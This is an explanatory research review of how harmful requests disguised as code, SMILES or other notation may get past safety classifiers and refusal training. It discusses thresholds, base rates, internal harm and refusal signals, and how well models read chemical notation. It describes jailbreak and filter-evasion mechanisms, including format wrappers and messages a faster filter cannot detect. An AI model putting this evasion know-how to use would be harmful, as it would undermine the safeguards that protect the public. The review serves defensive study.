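# Harmful requests disguised as code, chemical notation and other technical formats

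## How safety classifiers read a request, and what a technical format changes

Companies that offer large language models to the public try to keep them from helping with serious harm, such as making a chemical weapon or writing malicious software. They do this partly with safety classifiers, which are models that score a prompt or an answer for harm, separately from the model that writes the answer. Many safety classifiers are guard models, which developers build by fine-tuning a language model on examples of harmful and harmless text. Researchers often test the guard models Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard.

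Most of that training text is ordinary prose. Requests can also come in a technical format, meaning any other form, such as code, mathematics, chemical notation, a biological sequence or specialist jargon. A capable language model can often work out what such a request means. If the classifier in front of it can't, a harmful request gets a low score, passes the filter and reaches a model that can answer it. Evidence on how often this happens is hard to judge without knowing how the filters work and how researchers score them.

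### The layers of defense

The oldest defense is to train the model itself to refuse harmful requests, so the same network that could write the answer also produces the refusal. Developers can also add a separate input classifier, which checks the prompt, and an output classifier, which checks the answer.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. The input classifier is a language model that receives the whole prompt inside a description of the task and predicts a verdict as its next word. The output classifier runs while the answer is being generated. After each token (a word or part of a word), it estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and the system cuts the answer off if the estimate passes a set level. Later designs include exchange classifiers, which judge the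 answer together with the prompt, and activation probes, which are small classifiers that read the protected model's internal activations.

Researchers usually measure what each layer adds by the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that get an answer which a judge counts as harmful. Sharma and colleagues computed it on a sample of prompts from people whom Anthropic had invited to attack the system for a bounty. A model with no safety training gave harmful answers to about 16% of them. Refusal training reduced this only to about 14%, an input classifier to 2%, and both classifiers together to 0.5%. The 16% starting point is low probably because the attackers had altered their questions so much to get past the classifiers that even the model with no safety training seldom gave them what they wanted.

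The measured success rate of an attack also depends on how the judge defines a harmful answer. In that comparison, an answer counted as harmful if it reached half the detail of an unguarded model's answer. In a separate automated test, Sharma and colleagues required an answer to cover only a quarter of the topics, including at least two harmful ones. Attack success rates from different judges therefore can't be compared directly. A low rate can also mean that the filter worked, that the model refused, or that the model failed to turn the prompt into anything useful.

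Layered defenses may miss the same harmful requests. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) compares seven classifiers and probes in pairs and finds that 15 of the 21 pairs missed the same requests more often than independent failures would predict. Three defenses that each miss one harmful request in ten would together miss one in a thousand if they failed independently, but this finding is a reason not to count on that rate. Technical formats are a plausible common cause of joint failures. A model's abilities can extend to a kind of input that its refusal training does not reach, a problem called mismatched generalization, and a classifier trained on similar prose may miss the same inputs.

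### From text to a score, and from a score to a decision

A classifier turns text into a number, and the simplest method is easy to inspect. Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, trained a detector for prompt injection, which is text that tries to override the instructions an application has given its model. This task is related to harm classification but distinct from it, and the same mechanics apply to both. The detector gives a weight to each word and two-word phrase, adds up the weights of those in the prompt, and converts the sum to a score between 0 and 1. Apart from very common words, the terms with the largest weights included "disregard", "directives" and "hidden". A harmless question about why a certain override phrase is risky in a legal research tool scored 0.717 because it contained words typical of an attack. A text with none of the weighted vocabulary would score near the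 detector's default, regardless of what the user was requesting.

Guard models compute far richer features than word counts. Shire and Kim note that they have not shown their neural detectors rely on the same words, although the errors look similar.

The filter then has to turn the number into a decision. Two common types of filter let text through if its score S is at most a threshold τ and block it otherwise, according to *No Free Lunch With Guardrails* (Kumar, Birur and colleagues, 2025), a paper by employees of a company that sells such filters. Some guard models print only a verdict, "safe" or "unsafe"; they still apply a threshold, but the user can't set it.

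Recall is the share of harmful items that a classifier flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags. Lowering the threshold for flagging catches more harmful items but also blocks more harmless ones. Precision, the share of flags that are correct, depends heavily on how common harmful items are, while recall and the false-positive rate do not. Many papers also report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful item scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. AUROC measures ranking across all possible thresholds, so it can be high even when the classifier performs badly at the threshold in use.

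### The families of technical format

A bread recipe can be written as a data structure that programs exchange, such as `{"flour_g": 500, "water_g": 350, "salt_g": 10}`. A description of twelve pieces of fruit, with twice as many apples as pears, can be written as the equations a + p = 12 and a = 2p. Chemists write molecules as lines of text in SMILES, a notation in which ethanol, the alcohol in wine, is CCO. The letters stand for two carbon atoms and an oxygen, and the hydrogens are left implicit. Biologists write DNA in the letters A, C, G and T, and proteins with one letter for each amino acid. For example, the DNA triplet ATG corresponds to M, for methionine. A doctor may write "acute viral nasopharyngitis" for a common cold, which is still English but shares no words with the everyday name.

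These forms differ in how much ordinary vocabulary they keep. The recipe still contains "flour", which even a crude classifier that weighs individual words can use. The equations no longer mention the fruit, and CCO contains no English at all. Real requests also tend to mix notation with prose. "What is the boiling point of CCO?" is a routine chemistry question in which only the three characters of notation identify the substance. A guard model may well decode them, since its underlying language model was probably trained on some SMILES. But its reliability has to be established separately for each notation, because a good result on code is weak evidence about chemistry and even weaker evidence about proteins.

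### Code as presentation and code as product

"Harmful code prompts" can mean harmful requests written as code or requests for harmful code. In the first kind, the user takes a question that could have been asked in plain English and writes it as a program or a data structure, like the bread recipe above. In the second, the user asks, possibly in plain English, for a program that does damage when it runs. "Please write a program that scales my bread recipe to any number of loaves" is a harmless example of a request for code, written in ordinary prose.

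In *Code as a Weapon*, Young and Moody (2026) sort prompts by what they ask a model to produce. They pooled 6,675 prompts from eight public collections and had five language models vote on each one. The votes separated 4,748 requests for executable malicious code from 1,923 requests for harmful security knowledge. For example, asking for a keylogger (a program that secretly records typing) is a request for code, while asking how keyloggers work is a request for knowledge. The distinction seems robust, since an entirely different panel of five models had earlier labeled 3,133 of the same prompts, and the two panels agreed on about 94% of them.

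They separate the two groups because a single refusal rate hides how often a model refuses each kind of request. A model that refused 40% of the code requests and 90% of the knowledge requests would score about 54% on this pool, and so would a model that refused 54% of each. The first model is much worse at withholding working malware.

Seven of the eight collections consist of text prompts that ask for code, so the input is mostly the kind of language safety classifiers are trained on. If a model complies with such a prompt, the cause may be a weak refusal policy or a good pretext, so the result is poor evidence that writing a request as code gets it past filters. An output classifier, however, has to assess code whenever the model writes a program, even if the user asked for it in plain language.

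### Rare harm and high thresholds

The main constraint on a classifier's threshold is that most traffic to a public model is harmless. If 100 of 1,000,000 requests are harmful, a classifier with 90% recall and a 0.1% false-positive rate flags 90 of them, along with about 1,000 of the 999,900 harmless requests. Only about 8% of the flagged requests are therefore harmful.

In general, if harmful requests make up a share h of traffic, precision is

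recall × h / (recall × h + false-positive rate × (1 − h)).

Raising recall barely helps. Even a classifier that caught all 100 harmful requests would be right in only about 9% of its flags. The false-positive rate does nearly all the work, as the same million requests show when recall stays at 90%:

| False-positive rate | True flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
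| 1% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 90 | about 1,000 | 8% |
| 0.05% | 90 | about 500 | 15% |
| 0.01% | 90 | about 100 | 47% |

Precision rises when more of the traffic is harmful, just as it does when there are fewer false alarms. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) gives the example of a defense that stops 90% of attacks and disrupts 0.1% of harmless interactions, where one interaction in a thousand is an attack. That share of harm is ten times the share in the example above, and precision is 47.4%.

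In tests, detectors lose precision as attacks become rarer, as the formula predicts. Shire and Kim's best neural detector does very well on a roughly balanced test set of attacks and harmless prompts. Its precision is 0.893 with nine harmless prompts per attack and 0.070 with 999. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) reports a detector with an AUROC of 0.879 whose precision is 0.076 when 2% of cases are attacks and 0.0040 when 0.1% are. Precision also depends on how difficult the harmless cases are. At the 2% rate, it was 0.117 with only easy ones and 0.039 with only difficult ones. Precision on a balanced test set is therefore a poor guide to precision in deployment. *SITO* (2026), which tests a commercial text-safety service, addresses this by recomputing precision for assumed shares of harm of 1%, 5% and 10%.

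Developers respond by setting the false-positive rate first and accepting whatever recall is left. The prototype that Sharma and colleagues opened to attackers was built for robustness first and refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, too much for any product. For the next version, they searched for the thresholds that caught the most attacks while keeping false positives under set limits. On multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats, the limit was half a percentage point above the unguarded model's rate. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic by then usually calibrated to a refusal rate of 0.1% on WildChat, and that the final system flagged 0.05% of production queries.

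A threshold this strict is far above most harmless scores, so a harmful request must score very high to be flagged. An example with invented numbers shows how an unfamiliar format can reduce recall. Suppose harmless scores follow a bell curve, and all scores are measured in its standard deviations. A false-positive rate of 0.1% puts the threshold 3.1 above the harmless average. If harmful requests in prose follow a curve of the same width, they must average about 4.4 above it for recall to be 90%. If an unfamiliar format lowers their scores by 2, they still average 2.4 above harmless text and AUROC is still about 0.95, but recall at the same threshold falls to about 24%. To restore 90% recall, the developer would have to flag nearly 14% of harmless traffic, or about 138,000 requests per million.

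So a filter can fail even when its classifier still detects harm in a technical format, if the format lowers the score enough. Karne found the same pattern with indirect wording rather than a technical format. He set each classifier to flag 1% of 10,000 harmless prompts, then gave it indirectly worded harmful requests. WildGuard, a guard model, still ranked these well above harmless text, with an AUROC of 0.96, but flagged only 54% of them.

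A flag need not mean a refusal. In the system of Cunningham and colleagues, a first stage that uses little compute passes about 5.5% of traffic to a stronger classifier, and only the combined score leads to a block, so the first stage can flag requests on weaker evidence. This helps with strange formats as long as the second stage can interpret them. A lower threshold just for text with notation in it could also help, but it would wrongly flag more requests from chemists, biologists and programmers, who have the most legitimate reasons to write that way. Sharma and colleagues saw a more noticeable rise in false positives on chemistry questions than on general traffic.

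An unfamiliar format can raise the score as well as lower it. Shire and Kim tested their detectors on new subject areas without changing the threshold. A small neural detector caught over 99% of attacks that used the vocabulary of medicine, law and finance but 43.5% of those that used programming vocabulary, while the word-weighing detector still caught 91.6% of the programming ones. They also restructured harmless prompts about security, for instance by placing them inside a data structure. Their best neural detector wrongly flagged 81% of the restructured prompts, compared with 38% of the pool they came from.

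## Why safety training may not carry over to code and notation

During pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next word in an enormous body of text that includes program code, scientific papers and data files as well as prose. Developers then train it on a much smaller set of examples to follow instructions and to refuse harmful ones. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) traced the problem to this difference in breadth and introduced the term "mismatched generalization" for it. When safety training has not covered a kind of input that the model learned to handle in pretraining, the model answers harmful requests in that form as it would any other task.

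If Wei and colleagues are right, a format becomes a problem only once a model can read it. They gave models from 2023 the same harmful requests in plain English and in a standard computer encoding of text. GPT-3.5 Turbo usually could not understand the encoded requests, so it gave almost no harmful answers. The more capable GPT-4 read nearly all of them and refused most, but it answered up to a third, compared with 3% in plain English. The set had only 32 requests, but the more capable model was more vulnerable to the encoding. Wei and colleagues concluded that scaling alone will not solve the problem, because every new skill adds a kind of input for safety training to cover. They had no access to the companies' training data, so they could confirm this explanation only indirectly.

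GPT-4's many refusals show that safety training partly carried over, even to text that looks nothing like prose. The mismatch probably varies in degree from format to format. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) develops this idea by relating jailbreaks (prompts built to get past a model's safeguards) to the domains of language that training covers. Safety data probably include some code, since developers expect requests for malware, but very few protein sequences.

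### Three explanations and what each predicts

The simplest explanation is that code and notation produce very different internal activity from prose, so a network that learned to refuse harmful prose will not necessarily refuse harmful requests in these formats. If so, refusals should become rarer the less a format resembles the safety examples, and they should return when developers add examples in that format. The network should still refuse most harmful requests in prose, even those with unusual wording.

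Alternatively, a model's habit of completing technical tasks may outweigh its training to refuse. Wei and colleagues described a second failure, competing objectives, in which a prompt creates a conflict between two behaviors that training rewards, doing what the user asks and refusing. A model trained on millions of unfinished functions has learned to complete them. This can happen even when the input looks ordinary, so a plain-English request for a harmful program should also succeed more often than a question about the same harm.

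There is some evidence for this. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026) cites its authors' unpublished benchmark, in which 13 coding models refused nearly all harmful requests for information but fewer of the matching requests for programs. The gap ranged from 4.5 to 71.8 percentage points. The two sets of requests differ in what they ask for, so an unfamiliar input format probably isn't the cause. But the benchmark doesn't rule out that the gap comes from a shortage of program requests in the safety data.

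The model, or the filter in front of it, may instead have learned to judge harm by surface cues. Harmful training examples share a vocabulary, and notation removes it. If this is the cause, harmful prose without alarming words should also get through, and harmless text with alarming words should be wrongly refused or flagged. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) finds a related effect in refusal training. It defines "refusal triggers" as the harmless wording that remains in a harmful training example after the openly harmful part is removed. Harmless questions that a model wrongly refuses are closer to these triggers, in the model's internal activity, than harmless questions that it answers. Guard models can also rely on shortcuts, and *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) tests nine of them for whether they treat refusal-like phrases in an answer as a sign that the answer is harmless.

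A preregistered test provides evidence against cues as the main cause. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) separates whether a prompt is harmful from whether it contains alarming words. A Qwen model refused all the harmful prompts, with or without such words. In a further test that left more room for differences, the refusal rate was 66% for harmful prompts with alarming words, 59% for harmful prompts without them, and 12% for harmless prompts that contained them. Actual harm therefore affected refusal much more than single words did. But even the prompts without alarming words described something harmful in English sentences, unlike a line of notation. Cues can also be subtler than single words, such as how plainly a request states its aim, and a small filter may depend on cues more than a chat model does.

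The three explanations predict different results for three kinds of harmful request:

| Explanation | Request in notation | Prose without alarming words | Plain-English request for a program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the safety data | Answered; harm may or may not register internally | Refused | Refused |
| Habit of completing tasks | Answered, although harm registers internally | Refused | Often answered |
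| Surface cues | Answered; harm hardly registers internally | Often answered | Refused if alarming words remain |

Researchers can check the last two columns from a model's answers alone. For the first column, they have to look inside the model, because the answer looks the same whether the model failed to register the harm or registered it and answered anyway. This difference matters for defense because an activation probe can pick up the harm only in the second case, when there is a signal inside the model to detect.

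### Harm and refusal as separate signals

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, looked for the two signals in three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. At each layer, a model represents each token of the prompt as a long list of numbers, called activations. The researchers compared the activations at the last token of the user's instruction with those at the last token of the whole input, which follows a few fixed markers that end the user's turn.

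At each point, they averaged the activations of harmful instructions that the model refused (H) and of harmless ones that it accepted (S). They then took the cases that the model got wrong and computed, for activations a,

s = cos(a, H) − cos(a, S),

where cos is cosine similarity, a measure of how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction. A positive s means that an instruction resembles the refused harmful ones more than the accepted harmless ones. At the end of the instruction, harmful instructions that the model had accepted mostly scored positive, and harmless ones that it had refused mostly scored negative. At the end of the whole input, the pattern reversed. The activations thus reflected harm at the first point and the coming refusal or acceptance at the second.

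To test whether the harm and refusal signals have different effects, Zhao and colleagues turned each into a direction, the difference between two averages, and added it to the model's activations. Adding either direction can make a model refuse harmless instructions, so refusals alone can't show whether the signals differ. The researchers therefore added a question asking whether the instruction could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" or "No". For a harmless instruction, such as how to kill the lights in a room, the correct answer is "No", which is also a typical word of refusal. Adding the harm direction changed the answer to "Certainly", meaning the model now judged the instruction harmful. Adding the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No", because it mostly favored refusing words.

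The comparison is slightly uneven because Zhao and colleagues added the harm direction only to the tokens before the question but added the refusal direction to the entire input. The refusal direction had little effect otherwise. They describe the result as an existence proof and do not claim that it holds for larger models.

A model can apparently register harm and still answer. Many of the harmful instructions that the models accepted had a positive harm score. Some jailbreaks weakened the refusal signal but left the harm signal in place, whereas persuasive rewording sometimes weakened the harm signal itself. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) reports the same separation between recognizing harm and refusing in three code models. After fine-tuning on harmful examples, the models complied with the vast majority of harmful requests, yet a probe could still distinguish those requests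 from harmless ones. Because the researchers trained a new probe for each version of a model, this result shows that the information was still present, but the model may no longer have been using it.

### Where the two signals arise

Work from 2026 follows the signals through the layers. Weng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, studied 18 pairs of models, each pair consisting of a model before and after post-training. Every layer has an attention step, which brings in information from other tokens, and an MLP step, which processes each token on its own. Weng and colleagues trained probes to detect harm in the output of each step. To measure refusal, they converted the activations into a score z for each possible next token and computed

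R = log Σ exp(z) over refusing tokens − log Σ exp(z) over complying tokens.

The change in R across a step measures how far that step moves the model toward refusing.

Probes could already detect harm before post-training, and post-training did not systematically improve detection. It did strengthen the MLP steps' contribution to refusal in all 18 pairs. The median share of that contribution coming from the last quarter of the network rose from 23% to 64%. *Why Do Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content?* (2026) also traces refusal to late MLP steps, using a different causal method.

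This suggests a more specific version of mismatched generalization. Models seem to learn to recognize harm largely during pretraining, which covers many formats, and to refuse largely during post-training, which covers few. A model could therefore recognize harm in a format that post-training didn't cover without having learned to refuse there. Internally, this would look the same as the task habit, with a strong harm signal and a weak refusal signal. Testing plain-English requests for programs would help distinguish the two explanations.

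It is uncertain whether a model's ability to recognize harmful requests extends to notation. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) offers some evidence from a multilingual model that it might. A probe could identify a prompt's language 99.6% of the time at layer 1 but only 40% at layer 11 (chance was 17%). The middle layers also carried a harm signal shared across languages. If those layers discard much of the difference between languages, they might also discard some of the difference between a sentence and an equation. But the harm signal was weak, and weaker in Indian languages than in English.

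Weng and colleagues also found both kinds of failure when they compared jailbreak methods in three models. Wrapping a request inside another task left the weakest harm signal and succeeded most often, while two other methods left more of the harm signal but little push toward refusal. A technical format can also work as a wrapper, so the harm may not always register.

Even when a model detects that a request is harmful, its later layers may not produce a refusal. In *SafeDepth* (2026), 62 of 200 harmful prompts produced a positive danger signal at layer 20 and still ended in a harmful answer. Researchers disagree about how closely the danger and refusal signals are related in earlier layers. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* finds them almost unrelated at every layer, while *HARC* (2026) finds them closely aligned in the middle layers of Llama 3.1 8B and furthest apart in the late ones. The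 two studies define the refusal signal differently, which may explain the disagreement.

The harm signal also varies with the type of harm. Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026), in *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, tracked the signal in four model families and found that it rose steadily through the layers for harmful prompts and stayed roughly flat for harmless ones. It typically emerged around layer 7 for jailbreaks and layer 19 for social stereotypes. *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety* (2026) identifies signals specific to one category of harm, which can amplify the general harm signal in later layers. A probe trained on violent or hateful prose may therefore work poorly on chemistry, even if the model's activations encode the danger.

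### A filter that understands less than the model

A separate filter may not be able to read the format. A filter that never learned SMILES can't recognize CCO as ethanol, so it can't reliably score a string by the substance it names. Wei and colleagues therefore argued for "safety-capability parity", meaning safety mechanisms as sophisticated as the model they protect.

Many filters are far less capable than the models they protect. *GuardNet* (2026) describes a class of small detectors with 67 to 184 million parameters, which often read no more than 512 tokens at a time. A model with 8 billion parameters is over 40 times as large as the largest of these and can read far longer inputs. Small filters have less capacity to learn rare skills such as reading chemical notation, and developers have little reason to teach those skills if the filter's test set contains only prose.

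Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, proved that the gap cannot always be closed from outside the model. Their theorem states that there are models for which no prompt filter that runs much faster than the model can tell certain harmful prompts from innocent ones. The proof uses time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make but take a fixed, long computation to solve. One such puzzle asks for

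r^(2^t) mod n,

the remainder after dividing by n, where n is the product of two secret primes. As far as anyone knows, a solver without the primes has to square r, t times in a row, while the maker can use the primes to shrink the exponent first. With n = 7 × 11 = 77, r = 2 and t = 10, a solver squares ten times to reach 16. The maker reduces the exponent 1,024 to its remainder modulo 6 × 10 = 60, which is 4, and gets 2⁴ = 16 at once. With large enough numbers, a model that has time for all the squarings can recover a message that a faster filter cannot even detect.

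The theorem assumes that such puzzles are slow to solve, and Ball and colleagues concede that the model in their proof may behave in a contrived way. The theorem shows that a bad case exists, but not that ordinary code or chemistry is one. A filter with the right training can read CCO without a long computation.

This theorem would not apply to a filter as capable as the model. But if that filter needed as much computation per token as the model, checking each prompt would roughly double the computation needed to read it, and checking the answer would add more. Ball and colleagues add that an operator could use a trustworthy filter of that quality in place of the model, while an untrustworthy one would raise the question of how to align it. Anthropic's two-stage arrangement reduces the computation, but a request that the first stage classifies as harmless never reaches the second.

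Reading the protected model's own activations takes much less memory and computation, because the model has already interpreted the prompt. The theorem doesn't apply to this method, since it covers filters without access to the model's internals. Mohammad and Bayazıt's detector needs 262 kilobytes of memory, compared with about 14 gigabytes for a guard model with 7 billion parameters, and adds a few millionths to the computation for reading a prompt. They measured performance with F1, a score out of 100 that balances precision and recall. On the best of four protected models, the detector averaged 89.3 across eight test sets, compared with 87.8 for the best of four unnamed guard models. On the other three protected models, it scored below that guard model.

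The detector still has to learn from examples which activations indicate harm, so it can also miss harmful content unlike those examples. Zhao and colleagues built a detector from the harm signal in Qwen2 and compared it with Llama Guard 3. Their detector caught 75% of the persuasively reworded jailbreaks, compared with 18% for Llama Guard 3. On a public moderation set unlike its examples, it caught only 21.5% of the sexual content, compared with 92.4% for Llama Guard 3. After they added about 50 examples from that category, it caught 94.1%.

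## How well language models read chemical notation

Chemical notation poses a risk only once a model understands it, as with the encoded requests that GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly couldn't read. If a request identifies its substance only by a SMILES string, the model has to work out which molecule the string describes before it can give a useful answer. General-purpose models could hardly do this in 2023. Some reasoning models from 2025 could, at least part of the time, but estimates of how often vary widely. Two studies report success rates of 1% and 44% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on what looks like the same task.

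### How SMILES writes a molecule

Chemists often treat a molecule as a graph, with atoms as points and bonds as the lines between them. To write it in SMILES, a person or a program goes through the graph and writes down each atom. Two neighboring letters stand for atoms joined by a single bond, while = marks a double bond and # a triple bond. Parentheses enclose a side branch. A ring has no beginning or end, so the writer cuts one of its bonds and puts the same digit after the two atoms that the bond joined. Lowercase letters mark atoms in aromatic rings, an especially stable kind.

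Menthol, which gives peppermint its cooling taste, is

`CC(C)C1CCC(C)CC1O`

The first three carbons form a small group attached to a ring of six carbons, which begins and ends at the atoms marked 1. Those two atoms are bonded to each other in the molecule, although five other carbons come between them in the string. The O at the end is the oxygen of the alcohol group.

This string leaves out part of the structure. Three of menthol's carbons can each have their neighbors in either of two mirror-image arrangements, so the string fits eight different molecules, only one of which is menthol. SMILES can record these arrangements with @ signs, but many tests omit the signs.

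The walk can start at any atom and take the branches in any order, so one molecule usually has several valid strings. `CCO` and `OCC` are both ethanol, written from opposite ends. `OC1CC(C)CCC1C(C)C` is the menthol string above, written from the oxygen. Chemistry software can apply fixed rules to choose one canonical string for each molecule. Without this step, a filter that compares text with a list of known substances would miss the other spellings.

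A language model reads these strings as tokens, which can each hold several symbols. A tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, usually by merging character sequences that are common in ordinary text and code. It might cut the first menthol string into CC, (C, ), C, 1, CCC, (C, ), CC, 1 and O. Here (C joins an opening parenthesis to the first atom of a branch, and CCC holds three atoms of the ring. The second menthol string would break in other places. The model has to learn what each token contains before it can work out the molecule's structure.

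Tokenizers can split numbers badly too. In *SpecMol*, Shen, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained a chemistry model to work out structures from laboratory measurements. They note that a tokenizer may split 161.4878 into 161, the decimal point, 48 and 78. Writing every number in a fixed format raised their model's accuracy only from 25.5% to 27%, so bad splits seem to be a fairly small part of the difficulty, at least for numbers.

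### What reasoning models can do with a string

*Assessing the Chemical Intelligence of Large Language Models* (Runcie, Deane and Imrie, 2025) tested how well models handle SMILES without chemistry software. Its benchmark, ChemIQ, has 816 questions that require short written answers, so a model can't succeed by ruling out wrong options. Three reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, got 50–57% right at their highest settings, compared with 3–7% for three models that answered directly.

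The table shows the percentage of correct answers on some of the tasks. OpenAI's GPT-4o answers directly, while its o3-mini is a reasoning model. "Shuffled" means the string started at a random atom and followed a random order.

| Task | GPT-4o | o3-mini, low | o3-mini, high | Gemini 2.5 Pro, largest budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count the carbon atoms | 4 | 70 | 92 | 82 |
| Shortest path, canonical string | 11 | 41 | 89 | 72 |
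| Shortest path, shuffled string | 6 | 24 | 56 | 54 |
| Atom mapping, shuffled strings | 0 | 5 | 50 | 39 |
| Name the molecule, canonical string | 0 | 10 | 29 | 44 |
| Name the molecule, shuffled string | 0 | 8 | 28 | 33 |
| All 816 questions | 7 | 27 | 57 | 56 |

Much of the gain comes from more reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13% overall with a reasoning budget of 128 tokens and 56% with the largest budget. At its high setting, o3-mini produced about 19,000 tokens per question, compared with 33 for GPT-4o.

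The shortest-path task marks two atoms and asks how many bonds lie between them. A model can't reliably work this out from the positions of the letters. In the first menthol string, the second carbon is near the start and the oxygen comes last, but only three bonds separate them because the bond that closes the ring lies between them. Canonical strings made the task easier because they always started at one of the marked atoms, so a model could infer much of the answer from the position of the other. When Runcie and colleagues shuffled the strings, o3-mini's score at the high setting fell from 89% to 56%.

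Atom mapping is harder to pass by guessing. The model gets two different strings for the same molecule and must correctly match every atom in the first to its counterpart in the second. For a molecule of ten atoms, a random guess would be right about once in 3.6 million tries. At its high setting, o3-mini solved about half of the problems, including some with 24-atom molecules. It solved more than 60% when the two strings started at different atoms but otherwise followed the same ordering rules, which leaves stretches of identical text to match. Runcie and colleagues conclude that the models may rely partly on such shortcuts instead of rebuilding the whole molecular graph.

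Results were similar on naming, where the model must turn a SMILES string into a systematic name under the rules of IUPAC, the body that sets chemical naming standards. At its high setting, o3-mini correctly named 29 of 100 molecules from canonical strings and 28 from shuffled ones, but only 16 from both. Nearly half of its successes therefore depended on how the string was written, or on luck. For a safeguard, this means that a model's failure on one spelling of a molecule is weak evidence that it can't read the molecule at all.

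Naming a molecule also tests more than reading, because a model can read a structure correctly and still number its atoms wrongly. In a separate set of simple molecules, the same model correctly named all those built on a single benzene or pyridine ring, but only 40% of those built on naphthalene and 25% of those built on quinoline, which both have two fused rings. Fused rings are harder to follow in a string, and the rules for numbering their atoms are more complicated.

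Even so, the improvement over earlier models is large. Runcie and colleagues cite several studies, mostly from 2023, in which most models scored close to zero at naming molecules. Those studies generally accepted only one standard name per molecule, while ChemIQ accepts any name that the program OPSIN can convert back to the right structure. The looser rule can't account for the whole improvement, because GPT-4o, from 2024, still scored zero under it.

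### Why other studies find much lower scores

Two other studies from 2025 gave models the same kind of task and got results close to the earlier ones. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Chem-R*, and Shen and colleagues (2025) each compared their own chemistry model with general models.

| Study | When a name counts as right | Molecules | Share named correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runcie and colleagues | It describes the right structure | 100 drug-like molecules, handedness removed | Gemini 2.5 Pro 35–44% at high budgets; o3-mini 10–29% |
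| Wang and colleagues | It matches the reference name | 100 from public benchmarks | Gemini 2.5 Pro 1% |
| Shen and colleagues | Scored both ways | 100, at least some with handedness | GPT-5 1% by match, 6% by structure; Gemini 3 Flash 3% and 6%; o3-mini 1% and 1% |

The scoring rule explains some of the gap. "2-isopropyl-5-methylcyclohexanol" and "5-methyl-2-(propan-2-yl)cyclohexan-1-ol" both describe menthol's atoms and bonds, but an exact-match rule rejects whichever one isn't the reference. Shen and colleagues scored the same answers with exact matching and with a looser rule. GPT-5 gained five percentage points from the looser rule and o3-mini gained nothing, while ChemDFM, a model trained for chemistry, went from 20% to 38%. Exact matching can therefore considerably understate a model's ability, but even under the looser rule the general models score far below their ChemIQ results.

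The reasoning budget also matters, but it probably doesn't fully explain the difference in results. With only 128 tokens for reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Pro still named 16% of the ChemIQ molecules from canonical strings, far more than the 1% that Wang and colleagues found. A limit on total output length could lower scores more, because it can cut a model off before it answers. Shen and colleagues gave all models the same maximum length for each task. At its high setting, o3-mini used about 18,000 tokens per naming question in ChemIQ, so a limit long enough for models that answer directly might have stopped it early.

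The remaining difference is in the molecules, which are probably a large part of the explanation. Runcie and colleagues took theirs from ZINC, a database of drug-like compounds. They removed molecules with charged atoms, rare ring systems, certain complicated ring junctions or more than 30 atoms (not counting hydrogen), and they ignored handedness. Some of Shen and colleagues' molecules have several atoms whose handedness the name must specify. Their comparison code normally includes handedness, so a name with all the right bonds but one wrong arrangement would fail. Even at its low setting, o3-mini named 10% of the ChemIQ molecules, ten times its score in *SpecMol* under a similar rule.

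Smaller choices can also change a score considerably. DeepSeek R1 scored 24% on ChemIQ when Runcie and colleagues graded its raw output and 50% after they used a script to find the intended answer in the text. In their main results, Wang and colleagues report a score of 17% for Gemini 2.5 Pro on "name prediction", the average of 1% for writing names and 33% for the reverse task of turning a name into SMILES. In a test of 100 molecules, chance alone can shift a score near 40% by about ten points in either direction.

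The looser rule is better for judging risk, because a model that gives a molecule a clumsy but accurate name has read it correctly. The 44% is therefore the more relevant figure for Gemini 2.5 Pro, as long as the molecules are as simple as those in ChemIQ. The lower scores are a reason not to assume the same success with complicated structures.

In *Chem-R*, Wang and colleagues started from Llama 3.1 8B, a general model about the size of many guard models. It scored zero on name prediction before they trained it. Ordinary fine-tuning on chemistry questions and answers, including about 920,000 pairs of names and strings in each direction, raised that score to 52%. A guard model of this size may therefore start out almost unable to name a molecule from its string, while the large reasoning model it protects succeeds fairly often. With training, though, a general model of 8 billion parameters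 can become better at this than Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### Recalling a structure and reading one

*ChemInsight* (Hu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) is a newer, harder benchmark of 203 questions, mostly in organic chemistry. The questions are grouped in 50 bundles, many of which build from easier questions to harder ones. The best of the ten models tested, Gemini 3 Pro, earned 27.8% of the points. Human experts earned 36.3%, so the models' low scores partly reflect how hard the questions are.

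Hu and colleagues conclude that SMILES is the main bottleneck because scores on questions with SMILES answers account for about 82% of the variation in the models' total scores. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because questions that involve generating a structure carry 172 of the 262 points, so differences on them would dominate the total even if SMILES were not the main bottleneck. These questions also require a model to write a string, often after working out a reaction, so a model could understand the string in the question and still write the wrong one in its answer.

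A set of 50 simpler questions tests some of these skills separately. Given a compound's everyday name, the models produced the correct SMILES string 29–57% of the time and the correct systematic name 45–79% of the time. Reasoning models answered about 90% of questions about a compound's properties correctly. Everyday names don't describe a structure, so the first two tasks test what a model remembers about known compounds. None of the three tasks directly measures how well a model reads an unfamiliar string, but together the results suggest that models know a lot about a molecule once they have identified it.

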